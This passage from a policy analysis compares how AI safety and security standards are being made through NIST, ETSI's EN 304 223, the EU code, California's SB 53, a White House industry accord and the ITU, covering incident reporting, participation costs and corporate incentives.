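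NIST has done some of its work in public and some in secret. In 2025 it published outlines for two "zero drafts", early texts it intended to pass to standards bodies, one on testing AI and the other on documenting models and data. In June 2026 a presidential order gave NIST and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Keeping tests secret makes it harder for attackers or developers to prepare for them, but it also prevents standards committees from building on them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now runs the equivalent of a licensing regime in "near-total secrecy" and without authority from Congress.

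ETSI's public work is the most advanced, though it covers security rather than incident reporting. ETSI has a companion specification on assessing conformity with EN 304 223, and ETSI (2026) announced a further report applying the standard's principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and disinformation. The ITU's Study Group 17 has begun a technical report on evaluating the security of AI agents. ITU records show that it told SC 42, JTC 21 and ETSI about the project in December 2025.

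Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure the main risks well. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can significantly alter a model's test results. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If a committee set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities today, it would probably choose a bad one.

Incident reports would be easier to standardise, because a committee can agree on the fields of a form without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A developer covered by both the EU code and SB 53 has to describe the same event under two definitions. A common form recording the time, the model version, what the model did and who was harmed would save that work and let the two authorities compare cases. The committee would also have to decide whether the form should identify the user.

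### Speed, cost and reach

| | EN 304 223 | EU code | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 19 months from consultation to adoption | About 10 months of drafting | Under 9 months from bill to signature | 4 months from signature to internal standards |
| Who decided the text | UK government, ETSI and national bodies | Independent experts and the Commission | State legislators and the governor | White House and six companies |
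| Legal force | None by itself | A way to meet legal duties | Law, with penalties | None |
| Who it reaches | Anyone who adopts it | Developers of the largest models sold in the EU | Developers of the largest models under California law | Six companies |

The formal route was not much slower here, mainly because the British government supplied a finished text that few people opposed. JTC 21, by contrast, had to write its standards while legislators were still changing the law, and its experts disagreed about what "risk" meant. California's nine months also make the legislative route look faster than it was, since the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before.

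Taking part in formal standards work is expensive. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) includes an estimate of $300,000 a year for one engineer who works on proposals and travels to meetings. At that rate, having an engineer follow JTC 21 full time for five years would cost $1.5 million, and its five working groups could easily keep one busy. Following EN 304 223 full time from consultation to adoption would cost about $475,000, though the actual cost would be far lower because a 16-page standard doesn't need a full-time engineer. A charity that spent a week answering the British consultation would have used less than $6,000 of staff time at the same rate, and would have commented on wording that ETSI later kept almost unchanged.

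Feldgoise and Sheehan read comments from 15 American organisations, 12 of which wanted the government to subsidise companies' participation. Subsidies might bring in more small firms, but they wouldn't help trade unions or human rights groups unless those groups could claim them too. Ten of the 15 also wanted broader exemptions from export controls. Many American companies had left working groups where Huawei was active because they risked breaking those controls by taking part.

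The routes draw on different expertise. ETSI's committee includes network operators, manufacturers, end users and governments (ETSI, 2026), so it is strong on security and weaker on matters such as employees' privacy. Legislators know less about the technology, but they are used to deciding who should bear a risk. The developers know their models better than anyone, and the accord relies on them almost entirely. For the EU code, independent experts led the drafting and developers commented, which used the companies' knowledge without giving them the final say.

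Neither SB 53 nor the EU code will do much for a country that takes its rules from the ITU or ISO. EN 304 223 is easier to adopt, and ETSI has mapped it to American and Singaporean guidance to encourage adoption. But it lacks the standing that ISO, IEC and ITU texts have under trade law, so a regulator in a small country has less reason to start from it. The ITU's Study Group 17 could give the British provisions that standing by adopting them as a Recommendation. Doing so would also spread the clause on logging users, unless someone amended it first.

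*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. If a frontier model helps to disable a hospital in a country without such arrangements, the developer may have to notify the EU or California, but neither set of rules gives that country a right to see the notification. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors included people from BSI, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the University of Cambridge, recommends shared incident reporting across borders. British and Chinese experts may therefore be able to work together on incident reporting at ISO or the ITU.

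### Who pays for safety

Commercial incentives give strong reason to think that safety standards will usually lose to surveillance standards. If a manufacturer earns $60 on each camera, an order for 5,000 cameras brings in $300,000, enough to keep an engineer in standards meetings for a year. Writing face search into a standard can help win that order, while a clause requiring the deletion of innocent passengers' records doesn't help sell cameras. Passengers would benefit from the clause, but they don't choose the equipment, and each has too little at stake to pay someone to attend the meetings. This fits the record at the ITU, where suppliers and operators edited many of the surveillance texts.

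The success of EN 304 223 doesn't refute this argument, because security has paying buyers too. A hospital that buys a chatbot loses money and patients' trust if someone hacks it, so it will pay for protection. A standard that protected people from the buyer would be a harder test. The provisions in EN 304 223 that offer such protection are its weakest, and the logging clause may even help an employer monitor its staff.

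Governments can create buyers for safety. When the AI Act made event logs compulsory for high-risk systems, it gave companies a commercial reason to want a logging standard. A city can do the same through a tender that requires cameras to delete unmatched faces within 24 hours. The manufacturer then earns its $60 per camera only if it builds the deletion function. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the British government as moving in this direction on cybersecurity, mainly through standards, procurement and product regulation. Such rules also have political support in the United States, where 73 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

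This reply is convincing only where the government wants the protection. Police in China also created demand through procurement when they issued tenders for Uyghur recognition. A state that writes both the law and the tender can make either kind of function profitable, so the passengers' protection depends on whether they can influence that state.

### Using safety standards to weaken regulation

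Companies may also support safety standards because they prefer them to stricter laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that preventing "overregulation" was one aim of the task force that later agreed the deadlines. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not prove that the companies signed in bad faith, and several had reason to fear another incident with their agents. But legislators who are reluctant to act can now say that the industry already has standards.

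Standards can also weaken a law by letting companies set their own limits. EN 304 223 tells operators to choose security controls by considering, among other things, "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A shop may tolerate a leak of customer data that its customers would not. The same problem made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. The phrase in EN 304 223 came from the British government's own code, so companies did not need to lobby ETSI for it. When a standard does support a law, companies can gain influence by helping to write it. Mueck, an Intel engineer who chairs ETSI's board, writes that those who contribute to harmonised standards can "shape the way market access is governed and implemented in Europe".

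SB 53 deals with part of this problem. The largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they use national and international standards, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Developers can follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's only if the state finds the federal rule at least substantially equivalent. This prevents a weak federal rule from replacing the state's, unless Congress overrides SB 53.

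The accord's minimum standards could help legislation if the companies publish them in January, because Congress and outside experts could then compare the six texts, adopt the strictest clauses and see what is missing. If the standards stay private, the companies can still cite them as a reason not to legislate, and no outsider will be able to judge their quality.
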